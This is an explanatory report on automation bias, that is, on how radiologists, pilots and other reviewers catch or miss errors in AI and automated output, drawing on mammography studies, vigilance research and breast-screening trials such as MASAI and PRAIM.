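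With CAD, the 44 weaker readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), while the six strongest readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 hardest (3.4 to 25.7). Without CAD, those six had recalled 40% of the hardest cancers and the other readers 29%. That drop would leave the six at about 26%, so CAD seems to have eliminated the advantage that made them the strongest. The software had correctly marked only 4 of the 15 hardest cancers.

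There are good reasons to be cautious about the result for the strongest readers. It amounts to about 13 recalls in 90 readings, and the researchers decided which readers counted as strong and which cancers as easy after seeing where the effect appeared. Regression to the mean may also explain part of it. The six strongest readers were chosen for their scores in the unaided session, and some of them probably did unusually well that day and would have done worse the second time with or without CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues argue that this bias was small, because readers' skill scores were only loosely related to their sensitivity.

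In the 2008 study, Alberdi and colleagues scored each reader's skill over both sessions, which removes most of this bias. They still found that the top 10 to 20% of readers did worse with CAD on moderately difficult cancers, in areas that CAD had marked correctly. So deference to wrong output cannot be the only cause. The researchers suggest that marks distract very good readers. They also suggest that, after enough false marks, these readers start to treat a mark on a borderline area as a reason to be less suspicious of it.

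### An AI that was wrong on purpose

A newer system that grades a whole mammogram gives the reader a conclusion to agree or disagree with. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how radiologists respond when that conclusion is wrong. The study used BI-RADS, a standard scale for grading findings from harmless to highly suspicious. The 27 radiologists believed they were working with a real AI product, but the researchers had chosen every suggestion themselves. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

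| Radiologists | Experience with mammograms | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | nearly 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An inexperienced radiologist corrected two or three of the 12 wrong suggestions, and a very experienced one corrected five or six. The lead researcher, Thomas Dratsch, had expected beginners to follow bad advice, but he said in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that the effect on highly experienced radiologists surprised him.

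These are the most dramatic results in this literature, but the drop in accuracy from 80% to 20% doesn't measure only the harm from wrong suggestions. Right suggestions presumably raised accuracy above what the radiologists would have managed alone, and wrong ones lowered it. Nobody graded the cases unaided, so we can't separate the two effects. If the cases with right and wrong suggestions were equally hard, the 60-point gap is the sum of both effects. For the very experienced radiologists, the sum is 37 points.

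A wrong grade is also a much smaller mistake than a missed cancer. A radiologist who chooses "highly suspicious" instead of "suspicious" will still send the woman for a biopsy. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI system was simulated. But it also calls the experiment the clearest estimate of automation bias it found.

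The beginners' deference was reasonable given that they rated the system's accuracy at 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2 out of 10. Their mistake was overestimating the system, which had been right on 38 of the 50 cases, and only 28 of the last 40. Like the readers who filled in Alberdi's questionnaire, they had seen many errors without realising how many there were.

### Watching readers' eyes

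*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Radiology*, July 2026), the most recent of these experiments, comes from Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. It used a real AI product and tracked where readers looked. Ten readers from the English screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases unaided, then judged the same cases with the AI six weeks later. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the AI was wrong in almost half of them. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked something harmless in another 14.

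On the cancers that the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% with the AI. The typical reader recalled 10 of these 14 women when working alone and 5 or 6 with the AI. On the false alarms, the typical reader correctly passed 3 of the 14 healthy women when working alone and 5 or 6 with the AI. Readers recalled fewer women in both groups after seeing the AI's marks, even though it had marked something on every one of these mammograms.

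That second result is odd if readers simply follow the machine. One possible explanation is that this AI scores each mark from 0 to 100 and displays marks with scores as low as 10. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman whose mammogram had three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the 10 readers wrongly flagged something on it without the AI, and only two did with it. A low score on an area that worried them may well have reassured them.

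Another explanation is that readers became more reluctant to recall anyone in the second session. Everyone did the unaided session first, so the study cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of seeing the cases again. A general reluctance would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, as happened on the two groups of errors. Alberdi's readers with CAD showed the same combination. Separating the two effects would require a group that read the cases twice without AI.

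The eye tracker recorded fixations, moments when the gaze rests on one spot. On cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations a second with the AI and 0.47 without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) attributes the missed cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". But a mammogram with no marks took a median of 25 seconds to read, and over that time the difference comes to less than one fixation. This hardly seems enough to explain why readers missed nearly half the cancers they had found before. In 2004, Alberdi's team proposed a second mechanism, in which the reader sees the suspicious area but decides it must be harmless because the software didn't mark it. This fits the figures better, since it would barely change where readers looked.

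Radiologists can also look at less of the image and still read it more accurately. In 2025, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists who read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer (*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*). With AI, their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, but they spent 5.4 seconds on the area of the cancer instead of 4.4. They became better at telling cancers from healthy cases, and their sensitivity rose from 82% to 87%, though the rise in sensitivity could be due to chance. Letting the AI direct the search helps or harms a reader depending on whether it points to the cancer, and the Nottingham team had picked cases where it often did not.

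### Why silence misleads more than a false alarm

When the software marks a spot that is not cancer, the reader can examine it, compare it with the same place in the other breast and reject the mark within seconds. A missed cancer has no mark to check, so the reader can catch it only by searching the whole image as carefully as if the software did not exist. The reader has to do this on every mammogram, because nothing distinguishes the one with the missed cancer from the hundreds that the software correctly left unmarked.

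At least with CAD, the absence of marks is also better evidence than a mark. CAD left roughly 7% of the cancers and 20% of the healthy mammograms in the trial unmarked, based on the ranges that Alberdi and colleagues give. An unmarked mammogram therefore had about a third of the usual odds of cancer (7 divided by 20), while one or more marks raised the odds by only about a sixth (93 divided by 80). A reader who had learned this from experience would rightly pay more attention when CAD marked nothing than when it marked something.

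The trouble is that the value of silence depends on how often the software misses cancers, and readers cannot see that change. In the follow-up set, CAD left 30% of the cancers and 60% of the healthy mammograms unmarked, so silence only halved the odds. Readers with CAD recalled 6% of the unmarked healthy women, compared with 12% for unaided readers, and 21% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 46%. Silence seems to have roughly halved recalls in both groups, so it spared a few healthy women a needless recall and cost a larger number of women with cancer a timely one. (The set had half as many unmarked cancers as unmarked healthy women, whereas a clinic would have hundreds of healthy women for each such cancer.)

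Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna, raised the same problem in an editorial on the Nottingham study. As Hall reports, she warned that radiologists who are used to an AI performing well may not notice when its performance changes after an update to the software or the mammography machine. She recommended that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases.

Learning to dismiss false marks takes practice, and readers who lack it can be swayed by them. The readers in the British trial had no previous experience with CAD. In the 2008 study's area-by-area comparison of their notes on mammograms of women with cancer, a false mark raised by 4.9 percentage points the chance that a reader would call a harmless area suspicious. A missing or wrong mark lowered by 3.7 points the chance that a reader would call a cancerous area suspicious. False marks therefore influenced these inexperienced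 readers at least as much as missing ones did. Results from the American clinics are consistent with a gradual change, since the extra recalls in Fenton's early data had disappeared by the time of Lehman's study.

Inexperience with the task itself has a similar effect. In Dratsch's experiment, beginners moved further than the other two groups towards grades that were too high. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a similar test in which nine readers looked for bulges in brain arteries. When the AI flagged a harmless vessel, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings both with and without the AI.

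Even experienced readers are not especially good at rejecting false alarms. With the AI, the typical Nottingham reader rejected 39% of its false alarms and caught 39% of the cancers it missed. The AI's marks did not make readers worse at judging the false-alarm mammograms, which people misread anyway. But readers were worse with the AI at catching the cancers it missed, which they mostly found when they worked alone.

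### Does it help to be experienced, or to look first?

Dratsch's very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many errors as the beginners did, while in Povyakalo's analysis CAD worsened the strongest readers' performance the most. These findings are compatible because Dratsch measured how many errors people caught, and Povyakalo measured how much worse they did than without CAD. If, for illustration, beginners alone would have graded 45% of Dratsch's 12 cases correctly and the most experienced radiologists 80%, the wrong suggestions would have lowered the beginners' accuracy by 25 points and the most experienced radiologists' by 35, although the latter still caught far more errors. More skilled readers can lose more accuracy by deferring because they would have graded more cases correctly alone. For a hospital deciding who should review an AI's output, the number of errors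 caught matters more, and experience helps readers catch them.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead readers even when they make up their own minds first. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan tested whether reading first helps, using six radiologists and 200 mammograms, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. They secretly shifted 30% of the AI's suggested grades by one category. Radiologists who saw the suggestion first followed the wrong grade in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they saw it after their own reading, they switched from a correct grade to the wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

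The difference of four cases is negligible, and the second figure is arguably more worrying because these radiologists had already reached the right answer. An error of one category is easy to accept, so they might have resisted a cruder error more. But Alberdi's readers also had instructions to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the CAD output, and this did not protect them. A reader who looks first still has to reconcile two opinions, and has little reason to prefer their own when the finding is borderline.

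Experience made some difference in Milan too. The two least experienced radiologists followed the wrong grade 42% of the time when it came first, and the two most experienced 30%. In a later session, the AI also displayed a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced its grade, and the radiologists followed wrong grades about half as often, 18% of the time. But they had already judged the same mammograms twice by then, so familiarity may explain some of the improvement.

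### What a test set full of errors can measure

In all these experiments, readers faced far more cancers and far more machine errors than they would at work. A reader in England who judges 5,000 mammograms a year sees about 45 cancers. If the AI missed a tenth of those, the reader would face four or five missed cancers a year, whereas the Nottingham readers faced 14 in a set of 60.

Studies that use test sets with many AI errors could overstate how often readers catch them. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's routine work over nine months. Six radiologists later judged all 100 in a single session. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers in routine work, where cancer was rare, than in the session, where half the cases had it. Readers may likewise be more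 alert to an AI's misses in a test than in routine work. The many errors in a test set also give readers more chances to notice that the AI is often wrong, though the questionnaires suggest that few do.

These studies also have biases in the other direction, which make readers look worse at catching errors than they would be in practice. Readers may take less care in a test because no patient suffers if they make a mistake, and in several of these studies they had little experience with the system they were using. A radiologist who has used an AI for years may know the kinds of cancer it tends to miss. Test sets also exclude things that readers normally rely on, such as a colleague's second reading.

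Small enriched sets therefore contain enough errors to show that wrong output changes decisions, and which kinds of error do so most, but not how many cancers a clinic would lose by using the AI. That depends on how often the AI misses a cancer and how much its correct marks help readers find the others. Suppose, taking the Nottingham result at face value, that readers' sensitivity falls by 32 percentage points on the cancers the AI misses. If the AI misses 10% of cancers, readers lose 3.2 points of overall sensitivity, and they find more cancers overall only if its correct marks raise their sensitivity on the other 90% by more than 3.6 points. If it misses 25%, as CAD did with some kinds of cancer, they lose 8 points, and its correct marks would have to add almost 11 on the rest. An AI that missed fewer cancers could therefore raise the number found even if readers caught no larger a share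 of its misses.

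## Why does checking weaken over time?

Checking weakens mostly because the machine is usually right. Reviewers who seldom find an error spend less time looking for one, turn their attention to other tasks and eventually lose practice at the work they are supposed to judge. Attention can fade within half an hour, but skill takes much longer to decline. Few experiments follow the same reviewers long enough to see a decline, so most of the evidence comes from comparing people who work under different conditions.

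### The job that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the problem in automated industrial plants. The designer automates as much of the process as possible and leaves the operator to notice when something goes wrong and take over. Both tasks are harder for someone who no longer runs the process.

Operators who take over need skills they have stopped using, and they need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time, and neither does anyone who must judge one step of a long task without having followed the rest.

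In the psychologist Norman Mackworth's best-known test, people watched a clock hand for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and 26 to 28% in each later half hour, so their attention dropped quickly and then levelled off. Bainbridge cited Mackworth's experiments and concluded that even highly motivated people cannot watch for faults for more than about half an hour when little happens on the display. This is a little too strong, because people in the test still noticed most of the jumps after the first half hour.

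A common way to hold operators' attention was to make them keep a log, but Bainbridge observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". People can also sign a form or click an approval button without checking what they are approving.

The hardest problem she raised is that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check it. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can follow, the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

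### Other work competes for attention

Reviewers usually have other work to do. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on complacency, which means watching an automated system less closely than it needs. The review found that complacency arises when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Both experts and beginners are prone to it, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

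In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh found that an automatic system's constant reliability led people to check it less, but only when they had other tasks to do. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while the system monitored the engine gauges. When the system's reliability stayed constant, they were noticing only about a third of its failures after about 20 minutes. When its reliability kept switching between high and low, they noticed about four fifths. Participants who had only the gauges to watch were good at noticing failures in both cases.

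Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias both come from how people allocate attention, and that a person can look at contradictory information without taking it in. This would fit the Nottingham mammography experiment, in which readers' gaze changed very little on the cancers that the AI missed.

### Waiting for the prompt

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on omission and commission errors. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed certain points on a map or a gauge went into the red.

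Half of the participants also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers warned them that the aid made mistakes but the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events, so the events were easy to notice. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted them. They caught 47% of the aid's 12 errors overall. Skitka reported only totals for a session of a little over an hour, so these figures show how much the aid reduced checking but not how quickly.

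Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

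Skitka suggested that people put less effort into a task they share with a machine, as they do when they share one with other people. Students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility did make more errors of both kinds. But they answered after the session, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

A better AI makes fewer errors, which makes each one harder for a reviewer to find. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 that people have more trouble finding targets when they are rare. They asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images, a simplified version of airport baggage screening. The first two columns of the table give their results, and the others apply them to 1,000 images.

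| Images with a tool | Tools missed | Tools in 1,000 images | Missed in 1,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 7% | 500 | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 100 | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 10 | 3 |

If the tools were an AI's errors, the catch rate would fall from 93% to 70% as the AI improved, but the number of missed errors would also fall, from 35 to 3. So a system can become safer even as the catch rate falls, provided the remaining errors are no more harmful than the earlier ones.

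*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) describes two changes that would explain such misses. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they report one, and they stop searching sooner. Some misses also happen because people get used to answering "nothing there" and do so before the target has registered. They correct many of these slips if they can take back their last answer, but this helps less when the target is hard to see.

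An error can also be rare because it is of an unusual type. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) analysed a game in which players screen baggage for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players have little at stake in a game, but radiologists also missed more cancers in routine work than in a test where half the cases had cancer. A reviewer who reliably catches an AI's usual mistakes may therefore still miss a type of mistake that almost never occurs.

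### Correcting takes more work than agreeing

Agreeing with a machine often takes one click, while disagreeing means finding the right answer. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this difference in the 2,784-participant experiment that the *International AI Safety Report* cites. Participants checked whether an AI had picked out the right figure for greenhouse gas emissions from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the AI's suggestions themselves. All participants had to say when a figure was wrong, and half also had to type in the right one.

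The extra work of typing a correction made participants object less often. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones, so they were no less accurate overall (68%, against 66% for participants who didn't have to type one).

Four of the seven suggestions that counted towards these results were wrong. In ordinary work, where most suggestions are right, making it slightly harder to object might reduce the total number of errors, but it would still be a bad idea where a missed error does far more harm than a needless correction. The high share of errors also affects the study's finding that people with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate, since suspicion improves accuracy when most suggestions are wrong but might not when only 5% are.

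Detection depended much more on the kind of error than on the typing. Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. Each person judged ten tables, which Beck and colleagues acknowledge may be too few to show fatigue. Participants sped up from 71 seconds per table on the first three to 48 on the rest, but they may have been learning the task.

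### Losing the skill to check

Bainbridge reported a concern that early automated plants depended on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. Budzyń and colleagues looked for a loss of skill among doctors in a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The doctors then used it on some dates but not others, so the researchers could compare their unaided work in the three months before the change with their unaided work in the three months after.

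Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they started using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The drop of 6 percentage points could plausibly be as small as 1.6 or as large as 10.5. This drop matters for review because when the AI misses a growth, doctors can catch it only by spotting it themselves.

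It is less clear that the AI caused the drop. In the later period the doctors also examined 734 patients with the AI's help and found adenomas in 25.3% of them, still lower than their earlier unaided rate. Either the loss of skill outweighed the AI's help, or something else had changed, such as the patients or the workload. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired.

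Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to forget how to recognise a growth. If the AI was responsible, it seems more likely that doctors had got into the habit of waiting for it to highlight growths. That habit would be easier to reverse than a loss of ability.

### Does training help?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier tasks, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. Counting only the trials where the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3%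 and 18.2%.

Kahn and colleagues think the gap between cadets and the public may exist because cadets learn about AI and military decision-making, but the researchers did not assign anyone to training. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI chatbots had become common. Cadets also identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, but cadets may differ in other ways, such as motivation.

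The cadets did not seem more willing to accept correct advice. Kahn and colleagues counted them as rejecting it in 44.4% of trials, against 45.1% for the public. However, the number of trials is about what one would expect if the count included advice that agreed with a participant's first answer. (In the public sample, 702 people each did five easier tasks, with AI advice in four of nine conditions. That would give about 1,560 trials, and the actual number was 1,592.) If so, many participants counted as rejecting correct advice had already given the right answer. This would happen more often among the cadets, who were better at the task, and it could hide a greater willingness to accept correct advice when they were wrong.

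Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested training more directly, with 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. They told some students that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they had to. A third group also learned about automation bias and how to avoid it. The training about bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, probably because a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to check and a missing one doesn't. Working in pairs made no difference to either kind of error.

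Parasuraman and Manzey are more pessimistic and conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The results are compatible if training reduces some errors without eliminating them. Alberdi et al. (2009) say that organisations favour training as a remedy although it does not address all the causes.

### Could it be rational to check less?

If a system is nearly always right, checking everything it does is a waste of time. In the example from *Counting the Bandages*, a full check that caught 40% of errors would save time only if more than 11.25% of drafts were wrong. When 1% are wrong, a reviewer is right to skip the check, and the errors that get through as a result are not evidence of bias. The engineering psychologist Neville Moray made a similar objection to research on complacency. Even an ideal monitor with several things to watch will miss some failures, so to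 demonstrate complacency, researchers have to show that people look less often than they should.

The rare-target effect may be partly rational too. If a target is present half the time and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the most accurate policy is to report the target whenever the evidence favours it at all. If it is present only 1% of the time, the evidence should favour it by more than 99 to 1 before anyone reports it. People are therefore right to demand more evidence for rare targets, unless a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as it is in cancer screening.

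Skitka's students also gained from relying on the aid. They responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. But the aid was right on 88 events, so always following it would have scored 88, and the students' checking added less than one correct response. If they had kept the aid's benefit on those 88 events and matched the unaided students on the 12 where it erred, they would have scored about 95.

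That gap is hard to explain as a sensible saving of attention. The students with the aid were no better at the joystick task and reported just as much effort, so the attention they saved did not improve their other work. They also underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Since they believed it missed almost a fifth of events, they had good reason to look at the perfectly reliable gauges in front of them. The pilots who shut down an engine likewise broke a rule they endorsed.

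Rational deference should also vary with the reliability of the advice and the stakes. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. The comparable members of the public did so at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). In the emissions experiment, it made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, though participants may not have noticed the errors. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference either.

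People may check AI output more carefully at work than in experiments because they have more at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs, while many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task. The survey suggests that a lack of incentive causes much of the bias. This cannot be the whole explanation, because wrong AI output strongly affected experienced radiologists reading mammograms.

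A better test would vary the system's error rate and the harm from a mistake, tell reviewers about both, and record which evidence they look at. Reviewers who defer rationally would skip checks mainly where errors are unlikely or harmless. Inattentive reviewers would skip checks just as often where an error would cause serious harm, or would look at the evidence without noticing that it contradicts the system's output.

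Even rational deference can go wrong over time, because reviewers who rarely check are unlikely to notice if the system gets worse. Skipping a check also saves the reviewer time, while a missed error usually harms someone else, so a choice that is sensible for the reviewer may be bad for the patient or customer.

### When the catch rate should be lowest

These explanations predict that catch rates will be lowest in different situations. A break can restore a tired reviewer's attention but not a lost skill. Higher stakes should lead a rational reviewer to resume checking, but they do little to help someone who cannot recognise the error.

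| Reason for weaker checking | When it predicts the lowest catch rate |
| --- | --- |
| Fading attention | The reviewer watches for more than half an hour and almost nothing happens |
| Competing tasks | Other work needs constant attention and the system has been reliable for a while |
| Waiting for prompts | The system fails to flag a problem, and nothing else draws attention to it |
| Rare errors | The system seldom errs, and this kind of error is unusual even for it |
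| Effort of correcting | Approval takes a click, while a correction requires finding the right answer |
| Loss of skill | The system has done the work for months, and finding the error requires doing it unaided |
| Rational deference | Checking is slow, the reviewer believes errors are very rare, and someone else bears the harm |

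## Why have recent trials of AI in breast screening gone better?

Recent trials have probably gone better mainly because newer software gives far fewer false alarms than CAD while finding about the same share of cancers. The programmes that tested it also kept several people in the process and showed them the AI's output more selectively. In the largest randomised trial, radiologists with AI found more cancers than radiologists without it, and did a little over half as much reading. But these trials measured how well a whole screening system finds cancer and did not report how often people caught the AI's errors. A system can improve even if people catch few of them.

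### One reader for most women, two for the riskiest

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) took place at four screening sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to double reading without it. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

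The software, Transpara, gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists saw the score from the start, but they read the images without marks before switching on the AI's marks, which were available only for scores of 8 to 10. The software also flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of mammograms, and radiologists had instructions to recall the women concerned unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In both groups, radiologists could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.

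Lång and colleagues published results by score for the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Readers | Marks available | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 7 | One | No | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | One | Yes | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | Yes | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Only 7% of the women had a score of 10, but they had 85% of the cancers found. The trial therefore saved a lot of reading while keeping the second reader for most of the women whose cancers were found.

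*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the totals for the whole trial. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the other group (61,248 and 109,692), or 1.15 per woman instead of 2.07, counting the meetings. They found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. They recalled almost the same number of women without cancer in both groups (772 with AI and 765 without it).

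### Did AI reduce interval cancers?

A cancer found at screening doesn't tell us how many others the readers missed, so the trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers over two years. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, reported the final results in January 2026:

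| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether AI could cut the reading without causing many more interval cancers. It used a non-inferiority test: the researchers decided in advance that the AI system would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The system passed, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

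Many reports announced a 12% reduction anyway. AusDoc's headline was *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) wrote of "significant decreases". The 12% comes from 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Two groups of this size with the same underlying risk would often differ by 11 or more cancers by chance. An expert panel correctly describes the reduction as nonsignificant in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

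The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be chance (p = 0.031), but most of it comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer appear afterwards. With interval cancers counted as misses, radiologists found 338 of 420 cancers with AI and 262 of 355 without it. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group (93), its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. The AI group had 65 more known cancers, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number. Some of that gap may be chance. The rest is probably due to cancers that were still undiscovered in the other group after two years, and that would appear at a later screening or never.

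Whether this helps women depends on which cancers the radiologists found. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and these were mostly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, nearly all of them ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), but none of the increase was in the low-grade form that is most likely to be harmless. These results are encouraging, but the next screening round will be a better test, since it should contain fewer cancers if AI helped radiologists find them earlier. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said her team plans to study this (Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*).

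The trial also tested only one AI system in one country, with mostly experienced radiologists. Second readers could see the first reader's decision, as is normal in that region. Two readers who judged each mammogram independently might have been harder for the AI group to beat.

### A warning only after the reader has decided

The German PRAIM study tried a different workflow (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). It followed 463,094 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either radiologist finds something suspicious, the two meet with a senior colleague at a consensus conference to decide whether to recall the woman.

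The software, Vara, tagged 57% of mammograms as "normal". Radiologists saw this tag in their list of cases before they opened the images. They first read the other mammograms without advice from the AI, including those it rated highly suspicious. If a radiologist called one of the highly suspicious mammograms normal, an alert appeared with a box around the worrying area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the suggestion.

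| What happened | Women |
| --- | --- |
| The software rated the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| A radiologist called it normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The consensus conference recalled the woman | 541 |
| Further tests confirmed cancer | 204 |

Here the AI reviewed the radiologist's work, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Nobody yet knows how many women had cancer among the 1,156 whose alerts radiologists rejected.

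After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. More than half of the extra cancers were DCIS, the condition that CAD also helped radiologists find. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers, so the sensitivity of screening is unknown.

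### What if radiologists choose when to use the AI?

PRAIM did not assign women at random. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer or their usual software, and a woman counted as part of the AI group if at least one of her two readers used the AI viewer. Some radiologists read all the "normal" mammograms in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, for practical reasons such as the AI viewer lacking a zoom function for part of the study. As a result, the group without AI had a larger share of suspicious mammograms, and Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that this reading pattern caused "severe selection bias".

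They dealt with it by giving more weight to mammograms that, judging by which radiologists read them and whether they had a "normal" tag, could easily have ended up in either group. The results depend heavily on this step. Before the adjustment, detection was 8% higher in the AI group and recalls were 16% more common. Afterwards, detection was 17.6% higher and recalls were 2.5% less common.

The adjustment is sensible, since radiologists differ a lot in how many women they recall. It also passed a test in which the researchers compared groups with no real difference in AI use and found a difference of only 0.8%. But it did not distinguish between a slightly suspicious mammogram and a highly suspicious one. Among mammograms without a "normal" tag, the software rated 3.7% as highly suspicious in the AI group and 3.3% in the other. The AI group may therefore have had slightly more cancers to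 find. (One of the study's lead authors, Stefan Bunk, co-founded the company that makes Vara, as Science News' *AI helps doctors detect more breast cancer in the largest real-world study* reports.)

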